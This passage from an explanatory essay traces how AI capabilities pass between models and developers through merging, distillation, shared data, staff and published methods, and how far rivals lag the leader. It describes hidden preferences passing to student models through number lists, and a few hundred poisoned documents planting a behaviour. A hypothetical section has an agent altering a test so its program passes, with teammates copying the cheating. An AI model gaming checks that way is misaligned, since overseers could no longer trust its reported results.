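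Some of the resemblance may come from developers' tools rather than the models. About 30 per cent of derived models have documentation labelled as automatically generated, and unrelated developers who use the same software will produce similar records. So although the records are good evidence of which models descend from which, they are weak evidence of which abilities were inherited.

Laufer and colleagues left merged models out of their comparison of relatives because a model with two parents does not fit on a tree. They found that merges were considerably rarer than other kinds of descent. *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) reported that merges made up about 30 per cent of the models on Hugging Face's leaderboard for open language models. Both findings can be true if merging is rare among all uploads but popular with people competing for high scores. The family trees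 also omit closed models and unrecorded descent, so their neat shape is partly a result of which links the researchers counted.

### Family trees built from behaviour

When nobody has recorded where a model came from, researchers can look for clues in its answers. In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put 600 questions to each of 305 language models. They used software to turn the answers into numbers that represent their meaning, then compressed each model's results into a list of 128 numbers. The distance between two lists shows how differently the two models behave. A classifier using these lists told documented relatives from random pairs with about 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for assuming that models from the same company are related. The method worked just as well when the questions were strings of random words.

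The distances also helped fill gaps in the records. The makers of Vicuna and Orca 2 say they fine-tuned Meta's Llama but don't say which version. Vicuna's answers were closest to those of the base Llama models, while Orca 2's were closest to those of the chat versions.

Wu and colleagues then built a tree with neighbour-joining, a standard method in biology that works from distances alone. It grouped the known families correctly and roughly followed the order in which companies released them. But neighbour-joining gives every model a single place in the tree, even a model made by merging two others. If two models are 10 units apart and their merge is 5 units from each, the method will put the merge exactly halfway along the path between them. Wu and colleagues put the root of their tree at the middle of its longest path. If that path ran between these two models, the merge would sit at the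 root and look like the ancestor of its own parents.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, causes a similar problem. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model into several of Alibaba's Qwen models. Wu and colleagues' map places these beside other Qwen models, which reflects where their weights came from but doesn't show that they were also trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's model.

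Similarity between models also does not show how they came to share a trait. For example, Wu and colleagues list an undocumented relationship between Falcon, a model from Abu Dhabi, and a Qwen model for writing code. The two may have learned from similar data or from the same third model, or the method may have produced an error.

### Combining the weights of two models

Developers usually merge models by averaging their corresponding weights. This needs no further training, so an amateur with a good graphics card can do it. Minut and colleagues merged an English model that was good at mathematics with a Japanese one. On mathematics problems in Japanese, the merged model was 10 to 20 per cent more accurate than either parent.

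Averaging also weakens any trait that only one parent model has. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), the biologist Giorgio Gilestro connects this to an old argument about heredity. In 1867 Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin that if offspring were an average of their parents, each cross would halve a rare improvement until it disappeared. Gregor Mendel's work answered the objection by showing that parents pass on each gene whole or not at all. Jenkin's problem returns when AI developers average weights. If only one of four models has learned something useful, the average keeps that change at a quarter of its strength.

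Gilestro tested this on specialists, each made by adding an adapter for one kind of task to the same base model. On easy tasks, a model made by averaging three specialists got 87 per cent of answers correct, against 81 per cent for the best specialist. On hard tasks, the averaged model got 41 per cent, no better than the best specialist. Routing, which keeps the specialists separate and sends each question to the right one, got 50 per cent. It preserves every skill at full strength, but the developer has to store all the specialists and know which one to use.

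Merging can also fail completely. If two networks do the same calculations with their internal units in a different order, averaging them produces nonsense. For small image classifiers that had learned the same task, reordering the units to match before averaging removed almost all the damage. Reordering did not help when the two networks had learned to give the same images different labels. As the share of conflicting labels rose, the merged network's accuracy fell from 97 per cent to 3 per cent.

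Language models behaved in a similar way. Gilestro taught one specialist model to respond to "sort this list" in ascending order and another in descending order. The merged model did worse than either. Long separation did no harm by itself. In one test, two image networks had each forgotten the categories that the other knew. Each was right about half the time alone, but their average was right 95.5 per cent of the time.

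Gilestro compares such failures to the barriers between species, but here the barrier comes from conflicting behavior rather than how long the models have been separated. A developer can check for it before merging by asking both models the same questions and counting how often they disagree. Across 39 pairs, this count had a correlation of 0.45 with the damage from merging, which makes it a useful warning but far from a reliable forecast. The distance between the models' weights predicted almost none of the damage.

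Gilestro also followed three lineages of a small language model for six generations. Each lineage learned one new skill per generation and practised its old ones. All three eventually learned the same six skills, but in different orders, so at first each could pass on skills that the others lacked.

| Rule for merging | Accuracy across the six skills at the end |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 80% |
| Merge only when the result beats the unmerged parent | 79% |
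| Merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 66% |
| Merge with another lineage every generation | 27% |

The lineages that could refuse a merge led at first, by 68 per cent to 60, but later lost their advantage. Lineages that had to merge every time did well for three generations and then collapsed. Conflicting habits made each merge more harmful, but they did not explain the timing of the collapse, which came at about the same stage when Gilestro moved the two conflicting skills to the start or the end of the course. The timing may have depended on the age of the adapters or on how many skills they held, which rose together.

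By the end of the experiment, every lineage had learned everything and had nothing left to borrow, so the result is a poor guide to rivals that keep discovering different things. The language models in each merge also shared the same base. Models from different companies often have layers of different sizes, and then their parameters can't be paired one to one and averaged. Merging therefore works between close relatives, much as interbreeding does among animals.

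### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation needs no access to the teacher's weights. The student learns from the teacher's answers, so it misses anything the questions didn't bring out. Teacher and student can have quite different designs, because a language model can put much of what it has learned into ordinary text, and a student can form its own concepts from that text. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AIs would be too different to use each other's improvements. He was largely right about weights, but distillation avoids the problem by using text.

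Companies that sell access to closed models generally forbid customers to train competing models on those models' answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These figures don't measure how much the exchanges improved anyone's models.

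Proving such a charge from the finished model is difficult. Wu and colleagues suggest that comparing behaviour could help expose unlicensed copying, and mention an allegation that a proprietary model came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They concede that a developer who knew the test questions could train a copy to answer them differently. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models suggest that a student may also resemble its own base more than its teacher. The owner of a closed model can ban suspicious accounts or hide the model's intermediate reasoning, but someone could still train on any useful answers it sells.

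Repeated learning from model output has a cost of its own. If each generation learns only from the last, rare knowledge disappears, an effect that researchers call model collapse. Gilestro represents a model's knowledge as a set of items, each with its own frequency. The next generation sees *n* random samples of its parent's output and adopts the frequencies it observes. Diversity, *H*, is the probability that two random samples from a model are different. With four equally common items, it is 0.75. After *t* generations its expected value is

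*H*<sub>t</sub> = *H*<sub>0</sub> × (1 − 1/*n*)^*t*

Diversity falls because two items picked at random from what the child has learned have a 1 in *n* chance of coming from the same sample, in which case they must be identical. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as two samples from the parent. When *n* is 200, each generation loses 0.5 per cent of its diversity, which leaves about 61 per cent after 100 generations and 8 per cent after 500. The loss needs no selection against any variant and follows the same mathematics as genetic drift, the random loss of variants in a small population.

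Adding real data in every generation stops the decline. If a developer adds *m* real samples each generation, and *m* is much smaller than *n*, diversity settles at about 2*m*/(2*m* + 1) of its level in the real data. One real sample per generation preserves two-thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95 per cent, whether the training set has 200 items or 2 million, because the result depends on the number of real samples and not their share. Conservation biologists have a similar rule that one migrant per generation is enough to keep an isolated population from losing too much of its variety.

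A line of models could match the 95 per cent figure for *H* and still lose most of its rare skills, because *H* depends mostly on common items. A skill that appears in one of every 10,000 real examples would turn up in a batch of ten only about once in 1,000 generations. Even with 10,000 real examples per generation, it would have only a 63 per cent chance of appearing each time.

Real networks also depart from the formula. Gilestro trained an image generator on handwritten digits, then trained each successor on the previous generator's images. Within fifteen generations, the number of kinds of digit fell from 30 to one. Making 10 per cent of each generation's data real preserved all 30, but that was twice the share required in the exact model. Networks that generated sequences lost variety more slowly than the formula predicts. The formula works best as a baseline, and results may differ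 greatly from it for commercial developers, who filter model output and mix it with human writing.

### Hidden traits and shared origin

Distillation can pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a student model on them. The student became more likely to name that animal when asked for its favourite. This generally worked only if teacher and student had started from the same base model. Their explanation is that when two networks start out the same, training one to match the other's output on any subject pulls its weights towards the other's.

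This looks like a species barrier, since a hidden preference passes between closely related models but not between unrelated ones. Follow-up work suggests that the effect is fragile even between related models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students with LoRA, a common way of making adapters. With one setting, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers, compared with 9 per cent before training. But this happened only when the conversation opened with the standard instructions used in training, which identified the model as Qwen. Without them, the figure was 13 per cent.

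The strength of the effect also depended on the adapter's rank, which limits how complex a change the adapter can make. The preference for cats passed on best at a low rank, and the preference for eagles at a higher one. A preference for dolphins never passed on. None of the preferences passed on when Nief and colleagues trained all the student's weights instead of an adapter, and they did not find the effect in Llama 3.1. Switching the adapter off at the word "Qwen" removed most of the preference.

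They conclude that the effect is a by-product of training with adapters. That is convincing for the open models they tested. But Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's models using the company's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI has not published how that service works.

The comparison with species is also limited because shared origin matters for the hidden trait but not for ordinary distillation. A student model from an unrelated family can learn arithmetic from a teacher's worked answers without picking up the teacher's animal preferences. If more serious hidden faults spread the same way, a rival who copies a model by training on its answers may avoid some of them. The model's owner would be at greater risk of inheriting them, being more likely to train the next version from the same base.

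### Shared data, published methods and staff

Two models trained on the same web pages will resemble each other even if neither has learned anything from the other. This is Galton's problem again, except that the resemblance comes from a common source rather than from descent or borrowing. If the pages contain text that earlier models wrote, the new models are borrowing from those earlier ones. Developers also use models to generate training data. Gilestro cites documented cases in which models produced more than 98 per cent of the data for the stage of training that shapes a model's conduct.

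A trait may need very little shared data to spread. In an experiment that Gilestro describes, about 250 documents were enough to teach a rare behaviour to models of very different sizes, even though the largest was trained on about twenty times as much other text as the smallest. If a few hundred such documents got into a popular training dataset, models from many companies could acquire the same behaviour even if the companies had no contact. Developers can filter their data, but only for problems they know how to recognise. Private data spreads less easily.

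Published methods travel further than weights do, because a developer can apply them to a model of almost any origin. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, gives three examples of horizontal transfer between laboratories:

- attention, which lets a network relate each word to the other words around it
- mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text
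- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer

A paper on any of these methods passes on the design but not what a trained model has learned. Developers who borrow the design still need the data and computing power to train their own model. Papers also tend to leave out failed attempts and the small adjustments that made the method work, though released code preserves more of that detail. The simplest way for a company to hinder this kind of copying is not to publish.

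Researchers who change employers can take with them much of what papers leave out. They may remember which ideas failed, or how to tell early that a training run is going wrong. This is practical knowledge, like knowing how to prepare kava. The law protects trade secrets, and taking a file of weights would be theft, but a company can't easily stop former employees from using the judgement they developed there. Each person knows only part of how a large model is built, though, because the work is divided among many specialised teams.

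When a group leaves a company together to start another, the result looks more like descent. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, so it began with part of OpenAI's expertise, just as the corporate spin-offs Yudkowsky describes inherit part of their parent. An engineer who moves between established companies carries the same sort of knowledge between lineages that have already separated.

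### Habits that could spread between agents

Traits could also pass between AI agents while they work together, without any training. If one agent in a team cheats by altering a test so that its program passes, a teammate that reads the record might cheat too, because a language model's behaviour depends on the text it is given. Other agents might then copy either of them.

If one AI agent copied another's cheating, that would be horizontal transmission, like one islander copying another's canoe. The copying alone wouldn't change the lineage, because the habit would disappear when the session ended unless the agents saved it in shared notes. But if a developer trained the next model on records of the agents' work without removing the cheating, the habit could pass vertically to every copy of the new model.

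### Which lineage counts

| Channel | What passes | What blocks it | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | All the parent's weights, which training then alters | Closed weights; licences | Vertical |
| Merging | A blend of several models' weights | Closed weights; different designs; conflicting habits | Mixed |
| Distillation | Behaviour that shows in the answers | Limits on access; contract terms | Vertical within a company, horizontal between rivals |
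| Shared data | Whatever the texts teach | Filtering; private data | Neither, unless models wrote the data |
| Methods and code | Designs, without the learning | Secrecy; lack of computing power | Horizontal |
| Staff | Judgement and unwritten knowledge | Trade-secret law; specialisation | Horizontal, or vertical when a team founds a company |

Researchers do not agree on these labels. Dalla Riva counts both distillation and fine-tuning as reproduction. Gilestro describes both merging and training on another model's output as vertical, because information passes from one generation of models to the next. The vertical label makes sense when a company distils its own large model into a smaller one, but it is misleading when the teacher model belongs to a rival, because the student's company then gains an ability that arose in the rival's line of products.

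Much of the disagreement disappears once people specify which lineage they mean. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models descend from Alibaba's models by weights and from DeepSeek's by the reasoning they learned. As products, they belong to DeepSeek, which built them from Alibaba's weights. All three descriptions are correct, but a single family tree can show only one of them.

For the question of whether one developer could pull far ahead, the relevant lineage is the company, and borrowing is anything that passes between companies. If the leader keeps its weights secret, rivals can't fine-tune its models or merge them with their own. The leader can also stop publishing. Rivals can still hire its staff and, if it sells access to its best model, learn from the model's answers. The leader can prevent rivals from learning from those answers by keeping the model for internal use, but it then gives up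 the income from selling access.

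## Whether copying keeps AI developers level

Leading developers sell access to most of their best models, and in late 2026 their rivals were only months behind. Hanson expected something close to this in 2008. But rivals can keep pace without copying anything, and a lead can grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

### The lag of open-weight models

The lag is easiest to measure for open-weight models, because anyone can test them and their release dates are public. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

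On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

This kind of lag grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. If a developer released a model every 120 days, and each was 64 days behind when it came out, the average lag would be 124 days.

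Raschka's rule also favours the followers. Suppose closed models set records of 300 in January and 340 in July. An open model that scores 301 in August counts as one month behind, although it has barely passed the January record.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many tests into one score. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), so it was six to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

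Other measurements range from three months to ten:

- On its general index, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average since January at four months.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, recent open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.
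- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.
- *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. The lag was four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten on those with private ones.

Private tests are probably the better guide, because public questions can end up in training data and developers can tune their models to them. The choice of test matters for older models too. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, 71 days behind. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, used different tests and found that no open model matched OpenAI's GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

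### The gap among closed developers

The leading closed developers are closer to one another. In October 2026 Mantell and Stewart reported these scores on Epoch's general index:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 169 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 168 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 166 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 166 |

Google released Argon to the public on 13 October, six weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. With Argon, Google came closer to the top than it had since February.

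A difference of three points is small but probably real. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a 99 per cent probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, but only 72 per cent that it is more capable than Opus 5.5.

On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Epoch's average open-weight lag of four months corresponded to eight points, or about two points a month. At that rate, Fable 5.2 was about two and a half months ahead of the previous record and four months ahead of Argon. The conversion is rough because the pace of progress varies. No developer's released models were far ahead of all the others, and a company that had fallen behind could get back to within a few points of the top score.

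### Keeping pace without copying

Suppose two companies both buy each new generation of chips, but the second always receives them three months later. If the chips drive their progress, the second company will stay three months behind even if the two never exchange anything. Training on the same public data could have a similar effect, which is another case of Galton's problem.

Companies can also make the same discovery independently. In the last week of October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that computer scientists had used since 1999 to argue that many problems are hard. The hypothesis was about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions, each involving three of *n* yes-or-no variables, can all hold at once. It stated that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) time for some fixed *c* above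 zero, so adding a fixed number of variables doubles the minimum time. Both companies' models found algorithms that, for large enough *n*, run faster than any such limit.

OpenAI published first, in a paper dated 25 October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed on 27 October. Anthropic states that an internal research model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and that its researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. It describes OpenAI's result as independent and concurrent. If the 16 October date is right, Anthropic's core idea cannot have come from OpenAI's paper, which appeared nine days later. But Anthropic reported that date itself, and the date doesn't rule out an earlier private hint in either direction. The two models had probably also learned from much of the same published mathematics.

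People did borrow the result once it was public. Lance Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs by 28 October. They were simplifying a published proof, while Anthropic apparently had its own. Publication dates alone don't show this difference, because all three groups followed OpenAI within three days.

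A second pair followed four weeks later. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on 23 November Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and that OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Both prove that computing the permanent, a quantity calculated from an *n*-by-*n* table of numbers, requires very large circuits. Anthropic's lower bound on circuit size grows roughly as the exponential of (log *n*)^(4/3), and OpenAI's as the exponential of (log *n*)^(5/4), the weaker result. The difference fits separate work better than copying, although two versions of one idea can also give different bounds.

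The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company with an unpublished proof has a strong reason to release it as soon as a rival publishes one. Two proofs can therefore appear on the same day even if they were discovered weeks apart.

Sharing a tool can have the same effect as sharing chips. In July 2026, a doctoral student at MIT and two University of California cryptographers produced separate proofs for the same cryptography problem. According to Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*, both sides had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, in different ways. If one model gives many researchers similar ideas, they may reach similar results without seeing each other's work.

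### Why a fixed lag can hide a growing lead

If an AI's capability multiplies by *g* each year, and a follower repeats the leader's progress *L* years later, the leader is always *g*^*L* times as capable as the follower. For a lag of three months, *L* is 0.25.

| Yearly growth in capability | Leader's advantage at a three-month lag | Lag that would keep the advantage at 1.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.19 times | 91 days |
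| 10 times | 1.78 times | 27 days |
| 1,000 times | 5.62 times | 9 days |

In all three cases the follower eventually gets everything the leader has, after the same delay. The lead can therefore grow even if leakage doesn't slow down. If growth speeds up from twofold to a thousandfold a year, followers must copy ten times as fast just to keep the same ratio between the leader and themselves.

Test scores cannot give this ratio. A model that scores 174 on Epoch's index is not 3 per cent more capable than one that scores 169, because the index has no natural zero. The calculation makes more sense for a quantity such as the amount of research an AI can do in a day, but someone would have to measure that separately.

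The two measures behave differently when a new record is set. On 9 November the record on Epoch's index rose by five points, so every other model fell five points further behind it in a day, while Kimi's lag on Raschka's measure grew by one day.

### What slows copying down

Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic's refutation in October came from such a model. If the leader uses a new model internally for two months before selling access, while the follower releases its own at once, a public lag of three months means a real lag of five. With tenfold yearly growth, the leader's advantage is then 2.6 times rather than 1.8 times. If both companies hold their models back for two months, the real lag is still three months.

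Withholding a model from the public may not gain its developer much time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, only to selected defenders of important software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that Z.ai's open-weight model also had strong abilities of this kind. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch's results broadly support their findings. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, five points below Mythos Preview. Bogaart and colleagues also report that GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox in a controlled test, at about $1,000 each.

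Restricted access should have made it hard for Z.ai to train on Mythos Preview's answers. Z.ai may have learned from other companies' models or developed the skills itself. Either way, the restriction did not keep Z.ai more than several months behind.

Secrecy prevents copying but not rediscovery, so it gives a developer a longer lead on ideas that rivals are unlikely to find themselves. Anthropic kept its 3-SAT algorithm private for eleven days, so nobody outside the company could build on it, but OpenAI still refuted the same hypothesis.

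Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Chinese companies have still released the best open-weight models. But a company with an exact copy of a rival's model and a seventh as many chips could run only about a seventh as many copies of it. If AI does much of the research, the company with fewer chips would progress more slowly, even with the same model.

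A developer can use its best model to help build the next one, so being ahead may help it extend its lead. Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own research work, with one attempt at each and no human help. No model reliably met Epoch's standards. The best closed models were strongest at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and weaker at designing experiments and interpreting results. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

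A company whose own model is behind may therefore get less help with its research. But Epoch studies AI and does not build leading models, so its test can't measure how much AI speeds up research at a leading developer. The advantage is largest when a developer uses a model that nobody else can buy, or can afford to use a model far more than others can. Fable 5.2 scored above the recent trend, which might reflect AI's help with research, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is one data point.

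Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may gain a clear technical advantage by training directly on users' reactions. A company that publishes its weights does not see how people use the copies they run themselves. A rival with many paying customers could keep collecting users' reactions even if its methods leaked.

These barriers make different kinds of advance hard to copy. A rival can rediscover a method without seeing the leader's papers, but it can't acquire ten thousand chips or a million customers that way. Hanson's argument is strongest for ideas and weakest for resources that the leader can keep expanding with its income.

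### Scoring the 2008 predictions

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares the predictions the two men made from 2008 to 2013 with what had happened about fifteen years after the debate began. For each disagreement, its author asks which man's readers would have been more surprised by later events.

Yudkowsky gets two of the clearer points, for doubting Cyc and for expecting AI to arrive before brain emulations. The second counts for little because both men were very unsure about timing. Hanson gets three:

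- Learned content proved easier to share than Yudkowsky expected. Developers often reuse one network's internal representations in another system.
- Improvements spread between projects. Most developers adopted the same basic design, the transformer, so a better version could help with speech and images as well as text.
- Computing power mattered more than Yudkowsky expected. In 2008 he thought an ordinary desktop computer might be enough to run a mind of roughly human intelligence.

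The author considers two other disagreements too unclear to award to either side. One is how much AI would need accumulated human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero did without records of human games, but language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. The other is whether simple designs would work across many subjects. They largely do, but the author could not find a passage where Yudkowsky clearly predicted this. Overall, the author judges that Hanson did a little better.

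Readers disputed both points about sharing, which bear most directly on whether rivals stay level. One commenter argued that language models cannot exchange internal knowledge, only train on each other's outputs, and that averaging weights works only for image generators. Minut and colleagues' merged language models show that the second claim is too strong. Another commenter would have given a point to Yudkowsky because developers mostly train new systems without reusing old ones. That objection is fair for weights but not for methods, which rivals have copied widely.

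The scoring has larger limits. One person chose the predictions from a single book of about 700 pages and admits to skimming parts of it. The sample is small, and the two points about sharing overlap, so counting both exaggerates Hanson's lead. Most importantly, the scoring leaves out Yudkowsky's main forecast, that improvements would stay with one project during a takeoff lasting weeks or hours. The scored evidence comes from years in which people did most of the research.

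### What would count for each side

Lags that shrink as progress speeds up would support Hanson. If the yearly growth in capability rose from twofold to tenfold, the three-month lag would have to fall to about four weeks for the leader's advantage to stay the same. Epoch's average lag on its general index grew from three months to four, and from seven points to eight, between its 2025 and 2026 reports, while AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity had narrowed. Neither change so far is large enough to favour either side.

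Yudkowsky's forecast would gain support if one developer's internal models kept extending their lead through several rounds of rivals' releases, especially if those rivals had the published methods and plenty of chips. A single record like Fable 5.2's would not be enough, because a rival might match it within months. To check this, outsiders would need to know when each company first had a model of a given ability, as well as when it released one, because the lag between public releases could stay constant while a private lead grew.

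Neither kind of evidence would show that copying kept rivals close, but changes in access could. If a leader stopped selling a model and its rivals then fell further behind on skills only that model had, they had probably been learning from its answers. If they kept pace, as Z.ai largely did with hacking, they must have had another source or developed the skills themselves.

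## Whether more borrowing means faster progress

Copying affects how fast the whole field advances as well as who leads it. Hanson argued in 2013 that the great accelerations in human growth came from better ways of sharing innovations. If the same holds for AI, developers who borrow freely should together progress faster than developers who work in secret. Patent records support part of his case by showing that inventors build mostly from existing parts. But in some experiments, people who could all copy each other settled on one solution too early.

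### Counting combinations

A wheelbarrow combines a wheel with a lever, and a bench vise combines a lever with a screw. If many inventions arise this way, lineages that exchange parts have more combinations to try. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues describe the process with the TAP equation, named after their "theory of the adjacent possible", the idea that what can appear next depends on what already exists. *The TAP equation* (2022) gives this version:

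*M*<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − *μ*) × *M*<sub>t</sub> + Σ *α*<sub>i</sub> × C(*M*<sub>t</sub>, *i*)

Here *M*<sub>t</sub> is the number of items at step *t*, and *μ* is the share of them that disappears at each step. C(*M*<sub>t</sub>, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items, and *α*<sub>i</sub> is the fraction of those choices that produce something new. The sum runs from pairs up to the combination of all *M*<sub>t</sub> items.

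If only pairs count and nothing disappears, the equation becomes

*M*<sub>t+1</sub> = *M*<sub>t</sub> + *α* × *M*<sub>t</sub> × (*M*<sub>t</sub> − 1)/2

A shared collection of 100 items has 4,950 pairs, so if 1% of pairs succeed, they yield about 50 new items. Two isolated groups that each hold a different half of the items have 1,225 pairs apiece, and together they find about 25 new items. The other 25 discoveries need one item from each group. After three steps, the shared collection has about 600 items, while the isolated groups have about 230 between them.

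The advantage depends on the groups having different items. If both started with the same 50, pooling them would add no pairs at all.

The equation also assumes that inventors try every pair. If they had time for only 1,000 trials per step, they would make about ten discoveries whether they chose from 4,950 pairs or 2,450. Sharing would then help only if it led them to better pairs or stopped them from repeating each other's work. The equation also assumes that inventors retry the same pairs at every step, including those that failed. If they tried each pair only once, the shared collection would gain about 62 items in the second step instead of 111. The equation also counts trivial and useful inventions equally.

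These gaps make it a poor forecasting tool. In a continuous version of the pairs equation, the number of items becomes infinite after roughly 2/(*α* × *M*<sub>0</sub>) steps, where *M*<sub>0</sub> is the starting number. Starting with 100 items, that takes two steps if *α* is 0.01 and four if it is 0.005. Nobody can measure *α* for inventions that don't exist yet. *Biocosmology* (2022), which Kauffman co-wrote, calls the equation "simplistic and deterministic", and *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution* (2022) says it serves only to convey a general idea.

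*Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022) makes the much larger claim that the equation roughly describes the growing complexity of molecules over 13.8 billion years, of living species over 4 billion, and of human tools. But many processes produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise, so a rough fit to all three histories is weak evidence that combination caused any of them.

### What patents combine

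In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues used US patents from 1790 to 2010 to measure how often inventors combine technologies. Patent examiners label whatever is new in an invention with one or more codes from a list of about 161,000. One code, for example, covers the use of certain superconductors for measuring and testing.

Seventy-seven per cent of all the patents had at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had just one, but by the end of the period only about 12 per cent did. New codes and new patents grew at a similar pace until about 1870. After that, patents kept multiplying while new codes became much rarer, so inventors were increasingly rearranging existing parts.

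About 60 per cent of new patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had used, and the rest reused an old one. This split hardly changed in almost two centuries. Inventors also often combined parts from the same broad field. Codes fall into 474 broad classes, and in about half of recent patents with several codes, all of them came from a single class, up from about 30 per cent in the decades after the Second World War. Even in the patent for recombinant DNA, a founding technique of genetic engineering, 20 of the 24 codes came from one class.

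The slowdown in new codes may partly result from how patents are classified. When examiners create a code, they also apply it to older patents that contain the same technology, which moves the code's first appearance back in time. Some recent technologies may not have codes yet.

A list of 161,000 codes contains about 13 billion pairs, and Youn and colleagues found that patents had used only a tiny part of the possible combinations. This suggests that the number of parts matters less than the time, skill and money needed to find the few combinations worth making.

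The patents also don't show how much of this was borrowing between lineages. A patent gets the same codes whether a company combines two of its own earlier technologies or takes both from rivals. The study supports the claim that invention is mostly recombination, but Hanson's argument also requires the parts to come from other people.

### When everyone copies the best solution

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) tested whether too much copying can hold a group back. They recruited 144 students in Montpellier to play a computer game in groups of six. Each player mixed three ingredients at a time to make remedies for a virtual virus, and earned money according to how well the remedies worked.

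Two of the 56 possible starting mixtures gave players a new ingredient. One opened path A and the other path B, and each path led to better ingredients. To get beyond the third level, players had to combine the third ingredient from path A with the third from path B.

After each of 72 trials, players in 12 fully connected groups saw what the other five members had made. The other 12 groups were each split into three pairs. For the first 36 trials, players in these groups saw only their partner's results. After that, one player at a time visited another pair for three trials and then returned to their own pair for three.

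| Result | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the third level of path A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Reached the third level of path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Reached both | 0% | 58.3% |

All seven groups that reached both then combined them. All seven were partly connected, which would happen by chance only about once in 440 tries if the connections made no difference.

The fully connected groups did better at first. When a player found a useful ingredient, others adopted it within two trials in almost 70 per cent of cases. But once a group had advanced along one path, few players went back to the start of the other, which meant accepting lower scores. On average, these groups made their best remedy after only 35 trials.

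In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had happened to take the same path despite being isolated, so they had nothing to combine. In the other two, pairs on different paths met, and the less successful pairs switched to the better path before anyone had finished both.

The game's design favours partial isolation, because it rewards groups that complete two separate paths. In an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, which Derex and Boyd discuss, better-connected groups did better. Players in that experiment searched a map for the most rewarding spot and could jump anywhere on it, so an early choice didn't limit later ones. The remedy game also let players copy recipes perfectly, and no group could forget one. Outside the laboratory, isolated groups lose knowledge, as the Dorset people did in Henrich's account. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) accordingly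 concluded in *Divide and conquer* that an intermediate amount of separation is best.

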